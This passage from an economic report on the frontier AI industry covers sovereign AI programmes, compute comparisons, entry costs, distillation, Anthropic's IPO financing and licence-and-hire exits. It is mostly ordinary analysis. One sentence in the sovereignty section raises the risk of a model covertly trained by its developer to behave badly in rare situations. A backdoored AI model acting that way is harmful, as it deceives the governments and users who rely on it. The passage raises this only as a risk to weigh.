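India has a similar scheme with less emphasis on elimination. Its national AI mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, gives selected startups cheap access to chips. The first startup selected, Sarvam AI, released an adaptation of a Mistral model in May 2025 and presented its own 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026.

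### The efforts on one scale

Training compute allows a rough comparison across years. The figures for Falcon and Apertus come from the compute rule. Mistral and the Korean teams haven't published enough to apply that rule, so their figures assume 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip, the same rate assumed for Thinking Machines' Inkling, with Mistral's chips running for four months and a Korean team's for six. The comparisons use Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 in 2023 (2.1 × 10^25 operations) and xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 (5 × 10^26).

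| Effort | Training compute | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 18% of GPT-4 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1% of Grok 4 |
| One Korean team, second half of 2026 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3% of Grok 4 |
| Mistral Large 4, 2026 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 8% of Grok 4 |

The last two percentages are probably too high, because the newest American models may well have used more compute than Grok 4 did. Large 4 used about as much compute as Meta's largest Llama 3 model did in 2024. Emirati spending in 2023 bought a much larger share of a frontier training run's compute than Switzerland or South Korea has paid for since.

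National budgets are also small compared with the spending of large American companies. South Korea's $3.5 billion would cover about two days of the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, or less than three weeks at a tenth of that rate.

Of these efforts, only Mistral is clearly a serious frontier project. It trains from scratch, says it wants to be at the frontier, and can raise billions, although Anthropic spent more than five times Mistral's September round on computing and infrastructure in nine months. Cohere is a borderline case, since it trains its own models and now has money but focuses more on business customers than on building the best general model. Aleph Alpha stopped being a serious frontier project in 2024. Apertus and K2 lack the budget to compete at the frontier and, as far as their releases show, the intent. The Korean teams train from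 scratch, and one of them could qualify in 2027 if the frontier programme goes ahead, though that programme aims to match Chinese open models rather than to lead.

### Is it worth the money?

Sean Mullin of Toronto's Munk School thinks Canada and Europe need an alternative in case the United States or China uses its models as leverage, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. He doesn't expect Cohere to replace the American giants. A model a year behind the leading ones can still summarise medical records or answer questions about taxes. South Korea plans to spend 250 billion won on a public chatbot service that uses Korean models and can handle 10 million people a day.

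Building even a weak model can also teach people in a country how to build a better one. Ryu says that few Korean companies were trying to build their own models a year before his October briefing. By August, four Korean teams had trained models that Epoch AI listed as notable, and the only other countries on that list were the United States and China. If the Americans cut off access permanently, those teams could start on a larger model immediately, while a country without such teams would first have to hire people who are in demand worldwide.

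Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more theoretical defence. They score an AI system by a weighted sum of its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with local requirements. A regulated European bank might give compliance a weight of 0.30 and capability 0.20. A local model that was 0.4 worse on capability and 0.5 better on compliance would then lose 0.08 and gain 0.15. They conclude that beyond some size, a larger model suits such a customer less well. But this depends on their assumption that trust falls as models grow, which they haven't tested against real purchasing decisions. Their argument also supports running a model locally more than training one.

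The best argument against national training runs rests on that distinction. Grogan argues that holding a model's weights is enough to give a government control of it. On this view, a government worried about being cut off could download MiMo today and have a better model than Large 4, paying only to run it. It could then spend its money on data centres and on adapting the model to local needs.

A government that downloaded its models would depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their best weights, and Alibaba's latest flagship is already closed. It would also struggle to check whether the developer had trained the model to behave badly in rare situations. A tax office might accept these risks, but an army would probably want a model whose training it could inspect.

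Training models domestically doesn't remove the dependence on the United States either. Mistral, the Swiss universities and all the Korean teams use Nvidia chips, which the US government can also restrict, as it has just shown with its November rule. A country that already has the chips is better off than one that rents a model, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, but it would fall behind without new ones.

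Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned South Korea against buying datasets and other resources twice, for both its frontier programme and its model contest, and suggested upgrading the country's existing models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thought that if the frontier programme succeeded, users might prefer its model and have little need for the contest winners' models. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) criticised the government for spending 200 billion won before rethinking the contest.

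Ryu replied, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, that nobody could have predicted how fast AI would advance in 2026. That is a fair defence of the people who designed the contest, but it makes the next plan harder to justify, because South Korea is about to order chips for a programme that starts in March 2027. The Chinese models it hopes to match will have improved by the time it has trained any of its own.

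## Why rising costs did not limit the field to a few developers

Frontier AI has gained competitors even though the cost of competing has risen fast. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 for a few million dollars. South Korea's proposed frontier programme would cost $3.5 billion, and its organisers hope only to get close to the best Chinese open models. Cost increases this fast often leave an industry with a handful of firms, as happened with Boeing and Airbus in large passenger jets, and in 2023 there were good reasons to expect one or two developers to dominate frontier AI.

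### The case for one or two winners

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Developing a model costs a lot up front, while serving each extra customer costs little. Suppose development costs $1 billion and serving one user costs $60 a year. In the first year, the average cost per user is $70 for a developer with 100 million users and $160 for one with 10 million. At a price of $100, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses money.

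A leader can also adapt one large model to many uses more cheaply than separate developers could each build their own, and it can sign up scarce researchers, chips and data before its rivals do. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer had claimed that Google and OpenAI had no serious barriers protecting them from competition. Vipra and Korinek disagreed about the best models, but they too expected intense competition behind the frontier.

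Customer data could also make a leader harder to catch. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, modelled a "data flywheel", in which a better model attracts more users and their feedback helps the developer improve it further. A firm's stock of useful data, *D*, changes at the rate

*ηQ* − *μD*

where *Q* is the number of tokens the firm serves, *η* is how much useful data it gets from each token, and *μ* is the rate at which old data loses its value. If *η*/*μ* is low, an early lead fades. Above some threshold, the lead grows until one firm has the whole market. Zhang and Zhang think that training on user feedback has raised *η* and is pushing the industry over the threshold.

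Their numbers give this less support than they suggest. They say a market becomes unstable when

(*ηQ* / *μD*) × *θ*(1 − 1/*N*) × *γ*(1 − *α*) > *δ*

*N* is the number of firms, *θ* is how readily customers move to a better model, *γ*(1 − *α*) is how much extra data improves a model, and *δ* is how quickly a lead erodes. When the stock of data is steady, *ηQ* equals *μD*, so the first factor is 1. With their baseline of four firms, *θ* = 2.5, *γ* = 1.3 and *α* = 0.35, the left side is 1.58, above their *δ* of 0.6. They describe this baseline as below the threshold, but it is unstable under their own condition. Because the first factor is 1, the condition no longer depends on *η*/*μ*, so it can't be used to find the threshold.

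The market's history also fits poorly with a strong flywheel. OpenAI has had far more users than anyone else since 2022, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue and, for now, on the Intelligence Index. Ordinary chats may be poor training data, and records of programming work much better. In that case Anthropic's lead should be growing, but use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has grown rapidly in recent months, according to Mint.

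By late 2024, the gap that had worried Vipra and Korinek had closed. In their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they counted 16 developers with models that users preferred to the original GPT-4. The best model's answer to a given request had only a 55.3% chance of beating the runner-up's and a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-placed model's. They still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

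The natural-monopoly argument depends partly on a leader being able to serve everyone, which Anthropic can't do. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company told investors demand had consistently exceeded its supply of computing. A leader that is short of chips has to leave some customers to its rivals, however low its average cost would be if it could serve them all.

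### When entering is worth the cost

A firm that cares only about money should enter if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is its chance of success, *V* is the value of succeeding (the prize), and *C* is the cost of trying. Rising costs keep firms out only if the expected prize, *p* × *V*, rises more slowly.

Suppose an entrant had a 10% chance of success. If trying cost $1 billion in 2023, the prize had to be worth more than $10 billion to justify the attempt, and if trying costs $20 billion in 2026, that threshold rises to $200 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so the second bet could look better than the first even though it costs 20 times as much.

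Expectations of how much AI companies could earn have risen sharply. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and they inferred from the number of entrants that many firms expected far larger rewards later. Three years on, Mint reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts 2030 revenue of $636 billion for Anthropic alone, while William Blair, another investment bank, forecasts $414 billion. Goldman's forecast deserves more suspicion than William Blair's because Goldman was the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale.

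A company's valuation reflects both its chance of success and the size of the reward, so it can be roughly compared with costs. Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in April 2022, according to Grogan, to about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, roughly a 370-fold increase. If the cost of a frontier training run rose 2.4-fold a year, it rose about 55-fold over the same period. Anthropic is the most successful entrant, so its growth overstates how much the average entrant's prospects improved. But startups without a product also raised much more in 2024–26 than Anthropic did in its first large round.

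Entrants don't have to commit the whole cost at once. Suppose a place at the frontier costs $10 billion and is worth $150 billion, and a startup has a 5% chance of getting there. Its expected return is $7.5 billion, so it shouldn't commit the full $10 billion upfront. But it might be able to spend the first $500 million on a smaller model, with a 20% chance that the result justifies continuing and a 25% chance of success after that. Its overall chance is still 5%, but its expected cost falls to $2.4 billion because it will probably stop early. Scaling laws make this staged approach more practical.

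For an established company, the prize includes income it would otherwise lose, such as Google's from search.

The condition doesn't guarantee that entry is wise. Each new rival lowers the others' chances and probably the prize as well, because competition pushes prices down. Entrants may also overestimate their chances. If ten firms each believe they have a 30% chance of getting one of two places at the top, at least some of them are too optimistic, because their estimates add up to three places. A crowded field is therefore much better evidence of what firms and investors expected than that most of them will make money.

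### Leading and following

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate is based on 41 models and includes energy and a share of the hardware cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of the largest AI machines has risen more slowly, by 1.9-fold a year. Much of the difference arises because training runs have also become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

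A developer that only wants to match an existing model benefits from better training methods and cheaper chips, so its costs fall. Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train, frontier costs rise 2.4-fold a year, and the cost of matching a fixed capability falls threefold a year. After two years,

leading costs $100 million × 2.4² ≈ $576 million

matching the old model costs $100 million / 3² ≈ $11 million

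The threefold rate is a round number, and estimates differ. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a range of five to 14. If chips also provide 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, the cost falls about 3.7-fold a year, with a range of 2.4 to 7. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold.

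Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, by an estimate that Grogan cites. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, trained a model of similar quality for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though for a model far smaller than anything at the frontier.

| Annual fall in the cost of a fixed capability | Basis | Cost of matching the old model after two years | Leading costs how many times more |
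|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Retraining GPT-2 | $16 million | 36 |
| 3-fold | The example above | $11 million | 52 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | $6 million | 92 |
| 7-fold | Fast end of Epoch AI's range, with cheaper chips | $2 million | 282 |

At any of these rates, a company with modest funding can soon afford to match today's best model. But customers may not want two-year-old abilities, and a developer that wants to stay a fixed distance behind the leader has to keep spending more. At the threefold rate, staying one year behind a leader that spends $576 million costs $80 million. Staying seven months behind, the average Chinese lag, costs about $180 million, and staying four months behind costs about $300 million. These amounts grow 2.4-fold a year, as the leader's spending does.

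Vipra and Korinek's distinction between the frontier and the models behind it therefore holds up well, but so far more firms have paid to develop frontier models than they expected.

The price of a single run may also be a poor guide to the cost of leading the field. According to Grogan, Amodei said in April 2024 that models then in training cost about $100 million, some in development would cost about $1 billion, and runs might cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025–26. If costs had followed the long-run trend, a $100 million run would have risen to only $576 million by 2026. Grogan also reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and concludes that reaching the frontier no longer requires massive spending on pretraining. That may be true, but developers could have moved the money to reinforcement learning and experiments, which would leave the total cost of leading just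 as high.

### Where the chips and money came from

Startups usually rent their chips, and so do some of the leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. At full capacity, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is supplying a direct competitor and can spend the income on its own models.

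Renting chips removes less risk at this scale than for a startup. Suppliers want long commitments before they build, and the customer owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more. Other counts range from $417 billion to $807 billion, partly because some include agreements that are conditional or that Anthropic can cancel.

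A supplier that invests in a customer can accept a lower chance of success than an ordinary investor would, because the customer's purchases can repay part of the investment. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia pledged $15 billion to Anthropic, which promised in return to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Assuming the two suppliers together keep half of that spending after their costs, they would earn $15 billion, enough to recover their investment even if the shares became worthless. This calculation overstates the benefit of the deal if Anthropic would have bought the computing anyway.

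Some investors disliked the arrangement. Mint reported that Microsoft's shares fell 3% after the announcement and connected the worry to OpenAI's similar deals, including a promise to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Grogan argues that these deals drove the rise in training costs. In his account, a cloud company sets a startup's valuation by investing in it, gets the money back as sales, and then benefits when higher spending justifies a higher valuation. This criticism is reasonable when a supplier sets the valuation, but it applies less once outside investors pay more. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 also came mostly from businesses using its models.

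In Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which supply computing or parts for it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Nvidia bought $10 billion of the privately sold shares and that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available in the public sale.

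The suppliers bought Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They can therefore profit from Anthropic's success but can't use these shares to stop it from competing with them. This matters because Google and Microsoft build their own models.

Anthropic hardly needed the suppliers' money by then. It had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand before the sale (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Outside money had mattered much more in 2023, when Anthropic's operating loss was many times its revenue. The sale is better evidence that public markets will now finance a frontier developer on a scale that once required a company like Google. SpaceX had already raised $75 billion in June, so two frontier developers raised record sums on the stock market within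 six months (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Google and Meta could fund years of model development from advertising revenue, and Xiaomi could do so from sales of phones and appliances. These companies could wait longer for returns than a startup because their managers didn't have to convince new investors every year. But revenue from their older businesses no longer covers all the spending. In June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

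The companies with this money can also make entry harder for others. Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a cloud company can reserve scarce chips for itself, spread its costs over many services and put its own model into software people already use. He thinks rented computing and open-weight models lower some barriers, but entrants still depend on a few suppliers. A count of developers can therefore overstate how independent the industry is.

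### What followers can copy

Open-weight models reduce a follower's costs because a company can download a base model and do only the post-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, for example, cost about a twentieth as much as training its base model, so anyone who started from that published base model could skip most of the computing. A company that only adapts a model is not yet a serious project, but it can use the adapted model to win customers and gain experience before paying for its own pretraining.

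A company that trains a model from scratch can use an open-weight model to write training examples, filter web pages or grade answers. It can also copy the open-weight model's published architecture and compare its results with that model's at each stage, which helps it find mistakes earlier.

Distillation can make post-training data far cheaper. Generating 800,000 worked examples of 5,000 tokens each with GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, would cost $160,000. Paying people $50 per example to write them would cost $40 million. The leading American developers forbid customers to train competing models this way, but many open-weight models have licences that allow it.

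An open-weight teacher can also provide more information. Through an ordinary API, the student's developer usually sees only the tokens the teacher generated. With the weights, the developer can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. If the teacher gave "doctor" 60%, "physician" 35% and "banana" almost nothing, the student learns from a single example that the first two words are close alternatives. Learning this from the generated tokens alone would take many examples.

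Distillation also weakens the data flywheel. A leader might spend years collecting customer feedback, but a rival that trains on the leader's answers gets some of the benefit without those customers. The rival doesn't get the full benefit, because the answers don't show which requests the leader's model still handles badly. It still has to pay for a capable base model and for chips to serve its own customers.

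Open weights can hurt entrants too. Customers won't pay much for a model worse than one they can download, so each good free release raises the standard a newcomer has to meet. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models handled more than half of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. An entrant that releases open models could gain a large share of usage and still earn too little to pay for its next model.

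### Customers who can leave

Most business software that uses a language model sends it text and gets text back, so a customer can often try a different model by changing a few settings and rerunning its tests. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

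A newcomer can therefore win business quickly if its model is better or much cheaper. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, which suggests that customers don't stay with an old model out of habit. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the same quarter, partly because it offered discounts to undercut Anthropic, Mint reports. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were as good and cheaper (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

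However, customers who can leave don't necessarily do so. For every $100 that a group of Anthropic's customers had spent a year earlier, the group was spending about $900 as of September 2026, including those who had cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Demand has grown so fast that rivals could gain customers without taking many from the leader.

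When customers can switch easily, an entrant is more likely to succeed but stands to earn less, because the next entrant can take its customers just as easily. If customers see two models as identical, each developer has a reason to undercut the other until the price barely covers the cost of serving them. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it leaves nothing to repay the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought prices in 2024 were close to this level. If prices had stayed there, most developers would eventually have run out of money, and the natural-monopoly prediction might have come true after a few years of losses.

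Anthropic's accounts suggest the leaders have since moved away from that point. After paying to serve its customers, it kept 12% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The 2026 figure is 66% after partner fees and marketing. Prices fell over the same period, but lower serving costs and much higher usage outweighed the cuts. Customers evidently didn't see the models as identical, and the chip shortage probably also limited how far anyone wanted to cut prices. These figures are for the most successful developer, so they don't show that the tenth-best one can cover its costs.

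### Where the prediction could still come true

The cost of the newest models could outgrow the revenue that pays for them. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion in 2026. To reach $414 billion or $636 billion in 2030, revenue would have to grow 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than the 2.4-fold annual trend in training costs. At those rates, training would take up roughly three to four times as large a share of Anthropic's revenue in 2030 as in 2026. Developers with less revenue would reach the limit of what they could spend earlier. They could then switch to following the leaders, which would leave many companies selling good models but perhaps only two or three training the best ones.

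The cost of research computing probably threatens small developers more than the cost of the final training run. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and its own use of Claude. (Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing can't be right if the total was $8.95 billion, and may include salaries.) That is about $1 billion a month, and Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs each raised roughly that much in their first large round. A follower can copy the result of a successful experiment, but by then the leader has already paid for the failed ones and is working on the next experiment.

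This advantage would matter more if AI systems took over much of the research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. If AI systems did the research, a developer could turn extra chips directly into extra research without hiring more people. The developer with the most chips might then make the most discoveries and earn the most money to buy more chips. Distillation would still help followers copy finished models, but they might have less time to do so before the next one appeared.

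A fall in investment could remove rivals sooner. According to Marciniak, American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 to build networks for expected internet traffic, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002. Demand for data kept growing, as investors had expected, but not fast enough to pay for so many competing networks, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed.

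AI developers have made similar bets on future demand. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals with stated prices will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company has plenty of cash to cover a temporary gap, but it needs its revenue to keep growing rapidly. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and mid-November, partly because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off.

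The financing that helped rivals enter could make a downturn worse. If AI revenue were lower than expected, Google and Amazon could lose money simultaneously on their Anthropic shares, the computing they sell to Anthropic and the Anthropic models they resell. They might also cut their investment in other developers. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never comes in.

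Startups without revenue would suffer most, because *p* × *V* would fall just as they needed new money. Google and Meta could continue with income from their older businesses, and Anthropic could operate for some time on the money it raised in November. A crash would also lower *C*, since failed companies would sell or rent out their chips cheaply. Later internet companies benefited in this way from the fibre networks of the 1990s. But fibre lasts for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so new entrants would have less time to benefit.

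## Exits, takeovers and mergers since 2024

Six well-funded developers gave up training their own large models between March 2024 and the summer of 2025, while investment in AI was still rising. Three did so through licence-and-hire deals, in which a much larger company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the startup.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The first of these deals was between Microsoft and Inflection, a California startup. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection in 2022, and it trained its own models for Pi, a chatbot that people were supposed to treat as a companion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists its parts:

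1. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including Suleyman and Simonyan.
2. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement.
3. It paid for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the limits on how Inflection could use it.
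5. It lent some of the engineers back to Inflection for a while as technical support.

Inflection's shareholders kept their shares in a company that had lost most of its staff, so the startup had to pass Microsoft's money on to them. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares. Verdict reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the right to hire the staff. Some investors got back 1.5 times what they had put in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024).

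Microsoft's $650 million payment alone could not have returned 1.5 times every investor's money. It would cover that return on only about $433 million of investment, and Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Bloomberg's source said that investors would get their money back, so Inflection presumably used some of its remaining cash too. It also tried to pass on computing power that it no longer needed.

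| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger company | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Previous valuation | $4 billion | More than $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | Undisclosed | $2.7 billion |
| Who moved | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | Five co-founders and a few others | Two co-founders and 30 of about 130 staff |
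| What investors got | 1.5 times their money, for some | Their money back | About 2.5 times the last share price |
| What the startup did next | Sold its models to businesses | Built AI agents on its existing models | Ran its chatbots on open-weight models |

Adept was building agents that carry out office tasks in ordinary software. Its chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders joined Amazon's AGI team, according to an internal memo that GeekWire published. The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) says Adept's licence was also non-exclusive. Semafor reported that Adept's investors would get their money back.

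Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Google's deal brought them back to work on Gemini. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, a price that values the whole company at about $2.5 billion. EM360Tech reports that Character.AI then bought out its investors and gave ownership of the remaining company to its employees.

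The licences in all three deals are non-exclusive because such licences generally don't have to be reported to regulators. American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets to the competition authorities, and to wait before completing them. Regulators generally treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, but not a non-exclusive one, and companies don't have to report hiring people. A licence-and-hire deal can therefore move a team within days, whereas a takeover might take a year and fail.

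Microsoft, however, told the CMA that it had no use for Pi, Pi's users or another trademark because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. That is believable, since the team was clearly the valuable part, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft also needed a licence and a waiver. Those make more sense as a way to compensate investors who could otherwise have objected.

### What the competition authorities did

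The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring a team can count as a merger. The legal test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise can be a set of activities rather than a legal entity. Models go out of date quickly without the people who improve them, so the CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots.

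The CMA also needed to show that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product in Britain. It counted visits to 14 chatbot websites and found a combined share of 60–70%. Nearly all of this was ChatGPT, which the CMA attributed to Microsoft because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi had less than 5% each, so the combined share would have been below 25% without ChatGPT.

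The CMA found that it had the power to block the deal, but cleared it in September 2024. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots and wasn't gaining on the others. Its model was about as capable as many competitors' models, but rivals said they didn't worry about it. They could easily have copied Pi's more sympathetic style if customers had wanted it. No business that had considered Inflection's models told the CMA that they were more attractive than those of established suppliers.

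American authorities examined all three deals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid reporting a merger, and then asked Amazon for details about Adept, according to BusinessWorld's *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept*. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a civil investigation by the Justice Department into Google and Character.AI. These inquiries did not return the founders to Inflection, Adept or Character.AI. Even if an authority objects to such a deal, it can't order researchers to return to a startup they wanted to leave.

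### Why these three gave up

Inflection's main problem was a lack of customers. Pi was free, and Microsoft argued that so few people used it that subscriptions were unlikely to fund further models. Inflection left the race when it lost its founders, but their departure was probably not the underlying cause.

Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have required "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024). This suggests that it couldn't easily afford the next training run. BusinessWorld adds that Adept had not launched a successful commercial product. Investors might have been more willing to pay for the next run if it had.

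Character.AI made its deal with Google despite being popular. In January and February 2024 its website had a larger share of British chatbot visits than Anthropic's Claude, according to the CMA. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said afterwards that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and very hard to finance even for a very large startup, Benzinga reported. Character.AI could also now get a good model for free, because Meta had released its largest Llama 3.1 model days before the deal. That model was probably good enough for Character.AI's users, who wanted entertaining characters.

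Anthropic faced the same costs with fewer visitors, but it sold its models to businesses and had Amazon and Google as investors. Popularity therefore mattered less to a startup's survival in 2024 than whether customers would pay for a better model, or a backer would cover its costs until they did.

### Two Chinese startups that stopped

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023. In October 2024 it released Yi-Lightning, which briefly ranked among the best Chinese models in LMArena's user votes, and Lee said it had cost only about $3 million to train. Three months later he said 01.AI would stop training very large models because only the technology giants could afford to continue. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI continued with smaller models and then began selling business software built around DeepSeek's models.

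Yi-Lightning's price was low, but Lee was worried about the cost of training later models. DeepSeek was also about to give away a better model than 01.AI could sell. That free model took away the sales that could have paid for 01.AI's next training run.

Baichuan stopped more gradually. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had run the search company Sogou. Baichuan released several open-weight models in 2023 and raised 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in 2024, enough for a training run on DeepSeek's scale. But it increasingly concentrated on medicine, and in August 2025 it released a medical model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Using a free base model let Baichuan spend its money on medical data and testing, where it had fewer competitors.

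### Apple decides to buy

Apple could easily have afforded to compete. It makes more than $100 billion in profit a year and controls the phones on which many people use AI. In 2024 it introduced its own small language model that ran on the phone and a larger one for its servers, and sent harder questions to ChatGPT. It also promised a much more capable Siri assistant, but postponed it in March 2025. That July, Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's models.

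In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, less than a fiftieth of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025. The deal gives Apple a model near the frontier without the risk of building a bad one itself.

Apple had never released a model that competed with the best, so its decision to buy from Google is better evidence about companies that might have entered the field than about companies that left it. When several developers compete to sell good models, a rich company can expect reasonable prices and can change supplier if one falls behind, so it has less reason to become a developer itself. Apple's decision also gave Google a large customer, which helps pay for Gemini.

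### xAI joins SpaceX

xAI's merger with SpaceX was far larger than any of these deals, but it didn't remove a developer. It was the last of several transactions between Elon Musk's companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network, for $33 billion in shares, and in January 2026 Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI as part of a $20 billion funding round, according to Fortune (2026).

SpaceX then bought xAI itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* cites Nevada filings showing that the deal closed on 2 February 2026. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With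 xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes these valuations to unnamed people familiar with the deal. Because Musk controlled both companies, two independent sides might have agreed on different prices.

*xAI Blasts Off* described the merger as a way to get more funding for xAI's research, and SpaceX's record share sale four months later provided it. xAI needed the money to buy more chips. According to TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 555,000 Nvidia chips by early 2026, and Musk wanted more than a million by the end of the year.

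SpaceX had no frontier model before it merged with xAI, so the number of developers stayed the same. The merger made xAI less independent but also less likely to run out of money.

### A ledger from the start of 2024

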